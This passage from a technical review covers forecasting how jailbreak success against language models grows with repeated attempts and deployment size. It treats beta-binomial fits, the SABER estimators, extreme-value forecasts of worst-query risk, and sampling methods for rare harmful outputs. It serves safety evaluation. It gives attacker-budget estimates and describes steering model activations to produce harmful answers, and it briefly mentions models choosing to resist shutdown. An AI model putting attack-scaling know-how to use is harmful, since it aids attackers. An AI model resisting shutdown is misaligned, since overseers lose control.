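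This makes it harder to compare exponents between models. In Schaeffer and colleagues' fits, b rises steadily with the size of the Pythia model, from 0.19 to 0.37. Larger models may have thinner tails, but they also succeed more often, which puts them further along a curve of this kind and would raise the fitted slope even if their tails were no thinner.

Training can change the tail. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) analyses a simplified model of learning in which some cases are inherently noisier than others. The exponent grows with the amount of training data until it reaches a limit set by the noisiest cases. Levi saw the same rise and plateau when training a small language model on school arithmetic. On this account, b depends on both the model and the test set, which is consistent with the wide range of exponents that different models produce on Hughes and colleagues' 159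 requests.

Decugis and colleagues found that training can also flatten the curve. On a set of software-repair tasks, one common method lowered the fitted slope b from 0.39 to 0.34 because it improved the easier tasks more than the hard ones. A method that gave more weight to hard tasks left b at 0.39. They explain this using the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)). If training raises the log-odds of every task by the same amount, it multiplies every small p by the same factor, which affects the tail in the same way as a larger budget and does not change b. If training raises the log-odds of easy tasks more than those of hard ones, the distribution stretches and b falls.

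The algebra applies to any kind of success, including attacks, which they did not study. A safeguard that cut every small p to a tenth would force an attacker to make ten times as many attempts for the same success rate, without changing the exponent. A safeguard that mostly protected the requests already hardest to attack would lower b, and its benefit would be barely visible in a test at one attempt but would grow with the budget.

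### Requests below the resolution of the measurement

Forecasting is difficult under this theory because success at each budget depends on a different part of the difficulty distribution. Around a budget of N attempts, the requests whose outcome is still uncertain are those with a per-attempt success probability p near 1/N. An evaluator who makes n attempts per request can measure p only down to about 1/n. Schaeffer and colleagues say the data show roughly how many requests fall between 0 and 1/n, but not where in that interval they lie.

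With n = 100 and a target of 10,000 attempts, the problem looks like this:

| True p | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 10,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 10% |

The last three rows are almost indistinguishable after 100 attempts, but their outcomes at 10,000 range from near-certain success to probable failure. Suppose that 60 of 159 requests have had no success. ASR@10,000 will be close to 100% if their p is 1 in 1,000, but about 66% if their p is 1 in 100,000 and the other 99 requests all succeed. In the first case, the evaluator should also see about six requests of the same difficulty that succeeded once by chance, but a handful of requests with p near 1 in 100 could produce the same result. Testing more requests would not distinguish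 the two cases, as Singh and Singh's wide ranges showed.

A power-law forecast fills the gap by assuming that requests keep getting rarer below 1/n at the rate seen above it. Anyone who extends a fitted line makes this assumption, even without considering individual requests. Methods that model the difficulty distribution directly also make it, but their assumed tail can be inspected.

The unresolved requests also distort estimates of how many attempts an attacker needs. Meir and colleagues note that when b is below 1, as it usually is, the mean number of attempts to the first success is infinite, because the hardest requests dominate it. A real run has a cap on attempts, so its average is finite but depends on the cap. With b = 0.3, raising the cap tenfold makes the average about five times larger. The budget needed to succeed on half the requests does not have this problem.

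Whether the tail continues below 1/n depends on why it exists, and Schaeffer and colleagues offer only conjectures about that. They suggest that designers of test sets try to include problems of widely varying difficulty, and that researchers may focus more on results that show a clean power law. Neither reason implies that a new set of harmful requests, or a newly trained model, would have the same kind of tail.

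## Forecasting from the spread of difficulty across requests

A line through the success curve uses only the average success rate at each budget. An evaluator who makes 100 attempts at each request also knows how many requests never succeeded, how many succeeded once, and so on. Instead of fitting a curve, the evaluator can estimate the difficulty distribution from these counts and then compute ASR@N from it for any N. Growth at large budgets depends on requests with p near zero, which mostly have no successes to count, so the method has to assume a shape for the distribution, usually a beta distribution.

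### The beta-binomial model

The beta distribution gives p the density

f(p) = p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1) / B(α, β), for p between 0 and 1.

The positive numbers α and β are the parameters to estimate. A smaller α puts more requests near p = 0, and a larger β leaves fewer requests with high p. The average p is α/(α + β). The constant B(α, β) = Γ(α)Γ(β)/Γ(α + β) makes the total probability 1. The gamma function Γ extends the factorial to non-whole numbers, with Γ(m) = (m − 1)! for positive whole m.

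For a request with a known p, the chance of c successes in n independent attempts is C(n, c) p^c (1 − p)^(n−c). Averaging this over the density above gives the beta-binomial probability:

P(c) = C(n, c) B(c + α, n − c + β) / B(α, β).

Multiplying P(c) over all the requests gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of counts for a given α and β. The evaluator searches numerically for the α and β that maximize it. Requests with no successes need no special treatment, because each contributes P(0), the probability that a request drawn from the distribution fails n times in a row.

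Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in their simulations. With these values and 100 attempts at each of 159 requests, the model predicts about 42 requests with no successes, 16 with one and 11 with two. The ratio of requests with one success to requests with none is P(1)/P(0) = nα/(n + β − 1), which is close to α when n is much larger than β. This ratio, here 16/42 or 0.38, is therefore a rough estimate of α. The information about the hardest requests comes from those that succeeded only a few times, and the beta distribution extends the pattern to those that never succeeded.

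With α and β in hand, Levi's exact formula gives ASR@N:

ASR@N = 1 − Γ(α + β) Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) Γ(α + β + N)].

At large N, the ratio Γ(β + N)/Γ(α + β + N) is close to N^(−α), so

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α + β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α).

This is a power law in the failure rate with exponent α. The factor in square brackets, 1.69 in the example, sets its level.

| Attempts | ASR@N, exact formula | ASR@N, large-N form |
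| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.1% | below zero |
| 10 | 40.7% | 32.7% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 73.2% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 89.3% |

For small budgets, Feng and colleagues replace N in the large-N form with N + β + (α − 1)/2. At ten attempts, this gives 40.7%, the same value as the exact formula.

### From bins to likelihood

Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier fitted a difficulty distribution differently, to estimate the exponent rather than ASR@N itself. They started from each request's observed success rate, c/n. A beta density has no usable value when that rate is zero, so they divided the range of p into bins. They then fitted the distribution so that the probability it assigned to each bin, including the one below 1/n, matched the observed share of requests as closely as possible. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this estimate had about a tenth of the relative error of a fitted line and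 needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer samples for the same accuracy.

Kazdan and colleagues found that the binned fit is biased. When they simulated 10,000 problems with p uniform on [0, 1] and 100 attempts at each, it put too much weight on the left tail, which they attribute to the bins being wider at the low end. When they extended the method to forecast success rates on real data, its forecasts were consistently too low at large budgets.

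A more general objection applies to any fit that treats the observed rate c/n as the true p. As Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, tasks with identical success probabilities can show different success rates after a limited number of attempts. A fit to the observed rates counts this chance variation as variation in difficulty. The beta-binomial likelihood separates the two because it includes the randomness of the attempts.

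Kazdan and colleagues therefore replaced the bins with the beta-binomial likelihood. In a simulation with 64 problems and an average of only four attempts per problem, the typical (root-mean-square) error in forecasting success at 1,000 attempts was about 17 percentage points for the binned fit and 0.4 points for the likelihood fit. This was an easy test because p was again uniform, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1, so the assumed shape was exactly right. They also worked out the likelihood for a version with a third parameter, the largest possible p, which Schaeffer and colleagues had needed for a good fit, but it did not improve the forecasts.

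### Spending attempts on the hardest requests

An evaluator with a fixed total number of attempts does not have to divide them equally. Whether an easy request has p = 0.25 or p = 0.75 makes no difference to ASR@1,000, so attempts spent on telling these apart are wasted. Kazdan and colleagues choose each attempt as follows:

1. Find the requests with the fewest successes so far.
2. Among those, keep the ones with the fewest attempts.
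3. Pick one at random, make one attempt, record the result and start again.

Until every request has succeeded once, this amounts to going round the unbroken requests, making one attempt at each and dropping those that succeed.

Choosing attempts according to earlier results does not change which α and β fit best. The rule for choosing them depends only on results already recorded, so it multiplies the likelihood by a factor that does not involve α or β. The same is true of runs that stop at the first success, like those of Hughes and colleagues, so a beta-binomial fit can use such records directly, without the random reordering that flattened their curves. The line fit and the binned fit, however, need the same number of attempts at every request.

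The theoretical case for the rule comes from a simpler estimator, the naive plug-in. Kazdan and colleagues show that, with many attempts, its variance is smallest when the number of attempts at each request is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p)^(2N−1), which peaks at p = 1/(2N). For a forecast at N = 1,000, a request with p = 1 in 2,000 should get about 3,000 times as many attempts as one with p = 1 in 100. But an evaluator does not know p in advance, and Kazdan and colleagues only conjecture that a similar result holds for the beta-binomial fit.

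In their simulations, adaptive allocation helped most when there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones. It helped little or not at all when most problems were hard, because few were solved early enough to free attempts for the rest. Attacks on a well-defended model are likely to resemble this second case. On real data for mathematics, code and attacks, their forecasts were at least as accurate as the alternatives, and for some models the mean squared error was more than ten times smaller. However, they changed both the fit and the allocation, and they say the benefit of the allocation was difficult to isolate.

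If a request can never succeed, the rule gives it all the remaining attempts once every other request has succeeded at least once. An evaluator can prevent this by capping the attempts at any one request.

Meir and colleagues use the same rounds to estimate α without a likelihood. Suppose R requests are still unbroken after k rounds. Under the beta model, the next round breaks a share α/(α + β + k) of them on average. Dividing R by the number broken in the next round therefore gives, on average,

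k/α + (α + β)/α,

which is a straight line in k with slope 1/α. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 164 programming problems, a line through about the first 15 rounds gave α = 0.34. The success curve at large budgets gave the same value. In later rounds so few problems remained that the ratio became too noisy to use.

Their analysis also gives a reason beyond convenience to choose the beta distribution. If the density of p is proportional to p^(α−1) near zero, then the distribution of difficulty among requests still unbroken after many rounds approaches a beta distribution, whatever the rest of the initial distribution looked like. The result does not establish how many rounds are enough, and it does not apply if the tail has another form.

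### The SABER estimators

SABER, short for "scaling-aware best-of-N estimation of risk", is the method that Feng and colleagues built on the beta-binomial fit. Its plug-in version puts the fitted α and β into the large-N formula. (Despite the similar name, this is not the naive plug-in.) The anchored version starts from the measured ASR@n and uses the fit only for what comes after:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α.

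In the large-N form, the failure rate is a constant times N^(−α). Dividing the failure rate at N by the failure rate at n cancels the constant, which contains β, and leaves (n/N)^α. This is the share of the requests unbroken after n attempts that will still be unbroken after N.

Suppose ASR@100 is 60% and α is 0.4. The failure rate at 100 attempts is then 40%. Going from 100 to 1,000 attempts multiplies the failure rate by (100/1,000)^0.4 = 0.398, which leaves 15.9%, so the forecast for ASR@1,000 is 84%. Going to 10,000 attempts leaves 6.3%, so the forecast for ASR@10,000 is 94%.

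Anchoring removes one source of error. If the beta distribution fits the easy requests badly, the plug-in forecast can be wrong even at n, where the evaluator has already measured the success rate. The anchored forecast matches the measured ASR@n by construction. However, it needs a reliable ASR@n, which is harder to get when the number of attempts varies between requests. Feng and colleagues simulated such uneven records with an average of 50 attempts per request. When they forecast ASR@200, the plug-in version's average error was 0.8 points lower than the anchored version's. For larger budgets the anchored version was again slightly better. Feng and colleagues have also released a software package that takes success counts and returns forecasts.

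### How many attempts reach a target rate

A developer may want to know how much an attacker would have to spend to reach a given success rate. Solving the anchored formula for N answers this. For a target rate τ,

N ≈ n · [(1 − ASR@n) / (1 − τ)]^(1/α).

With ASR@100 = 60% and a target of 95%, the failure rate has to fall from 40% to 5%, a factor of eight. If α = 0.4, the required budget is 100 × 8^2.5, or about 18,000 attempts per request.

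| α | Forecast ASR@1,000 | Attempts for 90% | Attempts for 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 80% | about 10,000 | about 102,000 |
| 0.4 | 84% | 3,200 | about 18,000 |
| 0.5 | 87% | 1,600 | 6,400 |

As with the fitted line, the required budget is far more sensitive to the exponent than the success rate is. Raising α from 0.3 to 0.5 changes the forecast success rate by seven points but divides the budget needed for 95% success by 16. A small α means slow growth and a large required budget, as the table also shows. Feng and colleagues state the opposite in their commentary on this formula, but the formula itself is correct.

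They propose reporting the required budget as a measure of robustness and test it on three combinations of attack, model and judge. From 200 attempts per request, they forecast the budget for 95% success as 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The actual budgets were 484, 320 and 223, so the errors ranged from 4% to 19%. All three budgets were less than two and a half times the number of attempts already made, and the third was barely larger, so the test provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts like the 18,000 attempts above.

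### The test on 159 requests

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests and the same twelve combinations of attack, model and judge as the naive plug-in. The attacks were random changes to the text, a model trained to add text to the request, and a model trained to rewrite it. The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, both small and already behind the frontier, and both judges were automated. For each combination, they made 10,000 attempts at every request to establish the true ASR@1,000. They then drew 100 of those attempts at random for each request, made a forecast from them, and repeated this five times.

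The anchored forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for the naive plug-in. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for the anchored method, but the twelve errors in its results table average 1.66.) The naive plug-in is a weak baseline because by 1,000 attempts its forecast has levelled off at practically the measured ASR@100. Its error is therefore the average growth in success between 100 and 1,000 attempts, most of which SABER predicted.

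This also lets us check the exponents. The table covers the six combinations scored by the second judge, GPT-4.1-mini with instructions for classifying responses. The exponent used leads from ASR@100 to the forecast, and the actual exponent leads from ASR@100 to the true rate.

| Attack | Model | ASR@100 | Forecast ASR@1,000 | Actual ASR@1,000 | Exponent used | Actual exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
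| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 67.0% | 82.5% | 88.6% | 0.28 | 0.46 |
| Random changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4% | 88.9% | 88.0% | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Added text | GPT-4.1-mini | 58.9% | 70.0% | 72.2% | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Added text | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 1.02 | 0.46 |
| Rewriting | GPT-4.1-mini | 90.3% | 97.9% | 98.4% | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Rewriting | Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 0.45 | 0.56 |

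The exponents are less accurate than one would guess from the success rates. An error in the exponent has a limited effect on the forecast success rate over a tenfold extrapolation, especially when most requests have already succeeded, but it has a larger effect on the estimated number of attempts needed to reach a given success rate. In the first row, the exponent used implies that an attacker needs about 93,000 attempts per request to reach 95%, while the actual exponent, if it held, implies about 6,000.

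Across all twelve combinations, nine forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. Feng and colleagues acknowledge the tendency to underestimate and leave its cause to future work. One possible cause is that the likelihood counts every request, so a bad fit among the easy ones can shift α away from the value that describes the tail.

Forecasts were more accurate with more attempts per request and with more requests. The average error at 1,000 attempts was 2.3 points when forecasting from 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points from 200. Cutting the test set from 159 requests to 80 raised the error from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and cutting it to 40 raised it to 2.9.

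### Why rankings reverse

The two parameters explain why, against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes overtook a trained attack model by the fifteenth attempt. The trained model was the one that adds text to the request. With the HarmBench classifier as judge, Feng and colleagues fitted α = 0.37 and β = 2.14 to the random changes, and α = 0.16 and β = 0.44 to the added text. Putting these values into the exact formula gives:

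| Attempts | Random changes | Added text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 15% | 27% |
| 10 | 50% | 49% |
| 100 | 77% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 76% |

At 1,000 attempts, the actual rates were 93% and 75%. When α and β are both below 1, as they are for the added text, the beta density is high at both ends and low in the middle. Some requests succeed on almost every attempt, which produces a high ASR@1, and many others hardly ever succeed. Random changes rarely succeed on the first attempt, but they leave fewer requests close to p = 0, so repeated attempts raise their success rate more.

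The fitted curves cross at nine attempts rather than 15. They stay within four percentage points of each other from the sixth attempt to the fifteenth, so a small error in either curve moves the crossing by several attempts. An evaluator can forecast that a reversal will happen more reliably than the number of attempts at which it will happen. Under this model, the attack with the larger α always has the higher success rate at a large enough budget, however low its ASR@1.

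### What the forecast assumes

Like the formula for a single request, the method assumes a fixed p and independent attempts. The SABER test could not show what happens when these assumptions fail, because it drew attempts at random from a long record, which removes any trend or order. A model whose defences changed during the run would have appeared to have a constant p.

The beta shape is a stronger assumption. ASR@N depends on the averages, over requests, of p, p², p³ and so on up to p^N. Singh and Singh prove that success counts from n attempts per request determine only the first n of these averages, however many requests the evaluator tests. The beta distribution determines the rest from two fitted numbers. Singh and Singh compared beta-binomial forecasts with rates estimated from 10,000 attempts per problem on four of Brown and colleagues' sets of results. The forecast failure rates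 at 1,000 attempts were 6% to 43% too high on three sets and far too low on the fourth, which had one problem much harder than the rest.

How an evaluator should divide a budget between requests and attempts per request depends on whether the assumed shape of the difficulty distribution is right. In a simulation by Feng and colleagues with 10,000 attempts in total, the estimate of α was most precise with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. That division is good if difficulty follows a beta distribution. If it might not, more attempts per request are more useful than the simulation suggests, because only they determine further averages. An evaluator who makes few attempts per request is also less likely to discover that the shape is wrong.

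Finally, the forecast applies only to the mix of requests that produced the counts. Milletarì and Kundu define the difficulty distribution as the distribution of a system's success probability over tasks drawn from a population, so changing either the tasks or the system can change it. In their example, three quarters of the tasks have p = 0.2 and one quarter have p = 0.8, so the average success rate at one attempt is 35%. Reversing the proportions raises it to 65% with the same system. More attempts at the same requests cannot correct an unrepresentative mix, so an α fitted to a public test set may not hold for the requests a real attacker cares about.

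## Forecasting the riskiest request in a large deployment

The forecasts so far concern an attacker who makes many attempts at each request. A developer about to release a model must also account for the huge number of different queries that users will send, often only once each, because one bad response may be enough to cause harm. A query is one exact prompt, so two wordings of the same request are two queries, each with its own elicitation probability p. The queries with the highest p often account for most of the risk, but a small evaluation set may not contain any of them.

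Jones and colleagues developed a method for forecasting the highest p among the queries a model will process in deployment. An evaluator measures p for m queries and extrapolates to the n deployment queries, where n is usually much larger than m. (In this section, n counts deployment queries, not measured attempts.) The method assumes both sets of queries come from the same distribution.

### Three measures of deployment risk

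The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries. The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ, such as 50%, so it counts only queries that produce the behaviour routinely. The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad response when each query is sent once.

These measures can give completely different results. The table compares a deployment in which every query is slightly risky with one in which a few queries are certain to fail.

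| Measure | Every query has p = 1 in 100,000 | One query in 100,000 has p = 1, the rest p = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 0.001% | 100% if such a query turns up, otherwise 0% |
| Behaviour frequency, τ = 50% | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 queries | 1% | 1% |
| Aggregate risk, 10,000 queries | 10% | 10% |
| Aggregate risk, 100,000 queries | 63% | 63% |
| Aggregate risk, 1 million queries | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

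In the first deployment, no single query is dangerous, but the behaviour is almost certain to appear within a million queries. Blocking the riskiest queries would not help there, though it would solve the problem in the second deployment.

Jones and colleagues derive all three measures from one curve, Q(n), the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. They forecast the worst-query risk as Q(n) itself. For the behaviour frequency, they find the n at which Q(n) = τ and take 1/n. For the aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment by drawing p for each query, using the measured values for most queries and the forecast curve for the top 1 in m.

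### A line through the ten highest scores

The evaluation set can show Q(n) directly only up to about n = m. To go further, the evaluator proceeds as follows.

1. Convert each measured p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which runs from minus infinity to plus infinity as p runs from 0 to 1.
2. Estimate the survival S, the share of all queries that score higher, for each of the ten highest scores. The top score gets 1/(m + 1), the second 2/(m + 1), and so on.
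3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points by ordinary least squares. The slope a is negative. (This a and b are unrelated to the level and exponent of the success curve.)
4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds.

At that score, which we can write Q_ψ(n), the survival is 1/n. Putting this into the line gives

−log n = a·Q_ψ(n) + b, and so Q_ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

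Undoing the transformation gives the forecast probability, Q(n) = exp(−exp(−Q_ψ(n))).

Jones and colleagues print the second formula with log n − b instead of log n + b. This appears to be a sign error, since the preceding line of their derivation implies a plus sign. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, also give the formula with a plus.

Suppose that one query in 100 has p of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has p of at least 0.1%. A line through these two points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4.

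| Share of queries | −log p | Score ψ | p | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.01% | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | −1.93 | 0.1% | measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5.18 | −1.64 | 0.56% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.89 | −1.36 | 2.1% | forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.91 | −1.07 | 5.4% | forecast |

With the printed sign, the formula would give 97% in the first row, where the measured value is 0.01%.

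Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by 0.75, so −log Q(n) follows a power law in n. Hughes and colleagues fitted the same form to ASR@N, and it cannot give a probability above 100%.

### Why the line might be straight

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in large samples. Its central theorem concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the distribution of this maximum, suitably rescaled, converges as the number of draws grows, the limit must be one of three types. The relevant type here, the Gumbel distribution, arises from many familiar distributions, including the normal and the exponential. Far out in the tail of such a distribution, raising the score by a fixed amount cuts the share of queries above it by about the same factor each time. In the example, each increase of 0.29 in ψ leaves a tenth as many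 queries. Equal factors are equal distances on a logarithmic scale, so the points fall on a line.

In the other two patterns, the highest scores rise above any such line because the tail is heavier, or fall below it because the tail ends at a maximum. The theorem doesn't guarantee that ψ has a Gumbel tail, or that the top ten of a few hundred queries lie far enough out in the tail. Jones and colleagues argue for the Gumbel case by analogy. A model's training loss, which is also the negative logarithm of a probability, falls as a power law with more optimization, and picking the worst of n queries resembles optimizing over them. This analogy doesn't prove that the tail is Gumbel, so the case for the line depends on how well it forecasts.

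### Tests on dangerous information

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. They had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They measured p on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku (both now old) and on their base models. In the main test, p was the probability that the model would output one specific sentence containing harmful information. An evaluator can compute this without sampling if the model's token probabilities are available. The researchers used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000.

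The comparison method fits a normal distribution to all the scores in the evaluation set, which makes −log p log-normal. The many ordinary queries determine the tail of this fit. The table gives the mean errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Log-normal fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
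| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The gap is widest for the behaviour frequency because a moderate underestimate of the highest probabilities leads to a large overestimate of the n at which they cross the threshold.

The mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, is larger than the method's typical error. Forecasts of the worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000. If the 72% and the mean error cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of more than 2,000. Because the probabilities were small, the average errors in absolute terms were still below two percentage points.

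The line underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the log-normal fit did so in 72%. Jones and colleagues take 50% as the mark of an unbiased method, but a method that knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the risk about 63% of the time, because the chance that at least one of n queries exceeds Q(n) is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n. The line's 34% rate therefore means that it lies well above Q(n) more often than the figure suggests, which is the safer direction in which to be wrong.

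Increasing the number of evaluation queries from 100 to 1,000 cut the line's mean error from 2.0 to 1.3 orders of magnitude but barely improved the log-normal fit.

The probability of a single target sentence leaves out other ways of giving the same information, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test based on sampling. They took 100 to 500 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts had a mean error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the deployment would contain nothing worse than the evaluation set. This test was easier because the deployments had at most 10,000 queries and the probabilities were so high that the ceiling of 100% limited the error. In three quarters of the cases where the highest p was below 50% in evaluation and above 50% in deployment, the forecast was also above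 50%.

The method also worked on behaviour that no attacker was trying to elicit. Jones and colleagues used 100,000 different sets of standing instructions as queries and forecast how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer, such as resisting a shutdown, to a multiple-choice question. The mean error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the log-normal fit. They caution that such answers may not reflect behaviour in more open-ended settings.

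### Limits of the forecast

Jones and colleagues point out that a forecast from ten points is sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set. When they averaged the forecasts of behaviour frequency from many random evaluation sets, the mean error fell from 0.8 orders of magnitude to 0.4. They gave no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and suggest adding them as an improvement. They did not test deployments where the kind of query differed from the evaluation set, or where attackers adapted to the model. Their deployments were also at most three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation sets, whereas a forecast from 1,000 queries to a billion spans six.

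Schwarzer and Niekum have since analysed where the errors come from. Part of the error is due to chance and remains even when the tail is exactly straight. They calculated this part for a line fitted to the top ten of 44 queries and extended to a deployment of 891. Their result implies a typical (root-mean-square) error equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of about 25. Some of that error is unavoidable, because the worst query in a deployment also varies by chance.

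Chance also makes the forecast too high on average. The value 1/(m + 1) is the correct average for the share of queries above the top score, but the line uses the logarithm of that share, and the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. The top scores therefore tend to be rarer than the fit assumes, and the fitted line overstates how quickly risk grows with n. In the example of 44 and 891 queries, the average forecast would be right for a deployment about 2.7 times as large. Jones and colleagues had noticed that their forecasts were slightly too high, and more so over longer extrapolations. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias but not the scatter.

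Two other sources of error depend on the model and the queries. If the tail is curved, the forecast can be too high or too low. If deployment includes a rare and dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks, the forecast will tend to be too low. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of this kind. An evaluation set of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one, while a deployment of a million will include about ten. If the evaluation set has none, the line is fitted only to other kinds of query, and the ten points give no sign that any are missing.

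Underestimates also occurred on real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took user prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and defined p as the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Developers therefore cannot count on a safety margin from the tendency to overestimate that Jones and colleagues saw.

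Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that the forecast fits it. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error on new queries by factors of 14 and 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about three. They acknowledge that training a model against a risk score may lower the score without making the model safer.

### Measuring a small probability by importance sampling

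These forecasts all start from measured values of p, and ordinary sampling takes many responses to measure small ones. If p is 1 in 10,000, there is a 95% chance that 500 responses will include no successes. The estimate of p would then be zero, for which ψ is undefined. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem in their main test by using the probability of a fixed sentence, and they suggested importance sampling to measure the chance of any harmful answer.

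Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put this into practice. They alter the target model's internal activations to produce an unsafe version that gives harmful answers far more often. They sample k responses from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each response:

estimate of p = (1/k) × the sum, over the harmful responses, of (probability under the target model) / (probability under the unsafe version).

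Suppose the unsafe version answers harmfully half the time, and each harmful answer is 5,000 times less likely under the target model. About 250 of 500 responses will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/5,000. These weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 responses gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. The estimate is unbiased as long as the unsafe version can produce every harmful response that the target model can. To keep it from being too noisy, Angell and colleagues search for an unsafe version close to the target, sometimes by blending the two models or having the target finish a response that the unsafe version began.

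Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests and no jailbreak. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and the researchers report measuring probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weak at that level because 10,000 ordinary samples would contain one success on average and none about 37% of the time, and the researchers excluded requests with no successes.

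A precise estimate of p for one query may be a poor guide to p for another. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to attack, the estimates often shifted by several orders of magnitude. One rewording raised the estimate for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, from about one in a million to 19%. To estimate a deployment's risk, an evaluator therefore has to measure many queries and still forecast the rest.

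Angell and colleagues split 7,725 reworded queries at random, using 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation queries with p no higher than τ, the chance that the worst of n new queries exceeds τ is about 1 − F(τ)^n. These predictions were close to the actual results, but rewordings of the same request could fall on both sides of the split, which made the test easier. The formula also gives zero for any τ above the highest p in the evaluation set, so it cannot forecast a query worse than all those measured. Doing so would require a tail model such as Jones and colleagues' line, and Angell and colleagues did not fit one.

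### Sampling from the original model

Importance sampling can underestimate p without warning if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful answer that the target model does give, because most runs will miss that kind. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid this by drawing every word from the target model. They start many responses at once, each with an equal weight, and pause at intervals to group the partial responses by how they seem to be developing. They copy responses in sparse groups, drop some in crowded ones, and adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total weight. The estimate of p is the combined weight of the finished responses that the judge counts as harmful.

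The sorting does not have to be accurate, because a poor grouping makes the estimate noisier but leaves it unbiased. Likewise, the surrogate model in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) does not have to rank responses perfectly or estimate the probability itself.

For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, 10,000 ordinary samples gave p = 0.25%. With about a tenth as many samples, Liu and colleagues' method averaged 0.31% over five runs, and importance sampling averaged 0.57%. Their method had a clearer advantage in a test with a very small story-writing model, where they reused responses collected under a strict definition of harm to estimate the probability under a broader one. Importance sampling's estimate was 58% too low, while the versions of their method that used the model's internal representations were within about 2%.

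Both methods still need a lot of computation to measure very rare events. For another event in the story-writing test, with a probability of about 1 in 80,000, the best version of Liu and colleagues' method was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the probability itself.

### When only prompts and responses are available

An outside evaluator usually cannot alter a commercial model's activations. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only prompts and responses. It breaks one small probability into a chain of larger ones.

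They applied it to excessively long responses. They begin with 1,000 random prompts and keep the 100 that produce the longest responses. By making small changes to these, they generate 900 more prompts whose responses are at least as long as the shortest of the 100, and then repeat the selection. Each round represents a conditional probability of one in ten. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high reasoning setting, the cutoff rose from 878 tokens (word fragments) to 1,719 and then 8,118. Of the final 1,000 prompts, 335 reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimate is

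0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000.

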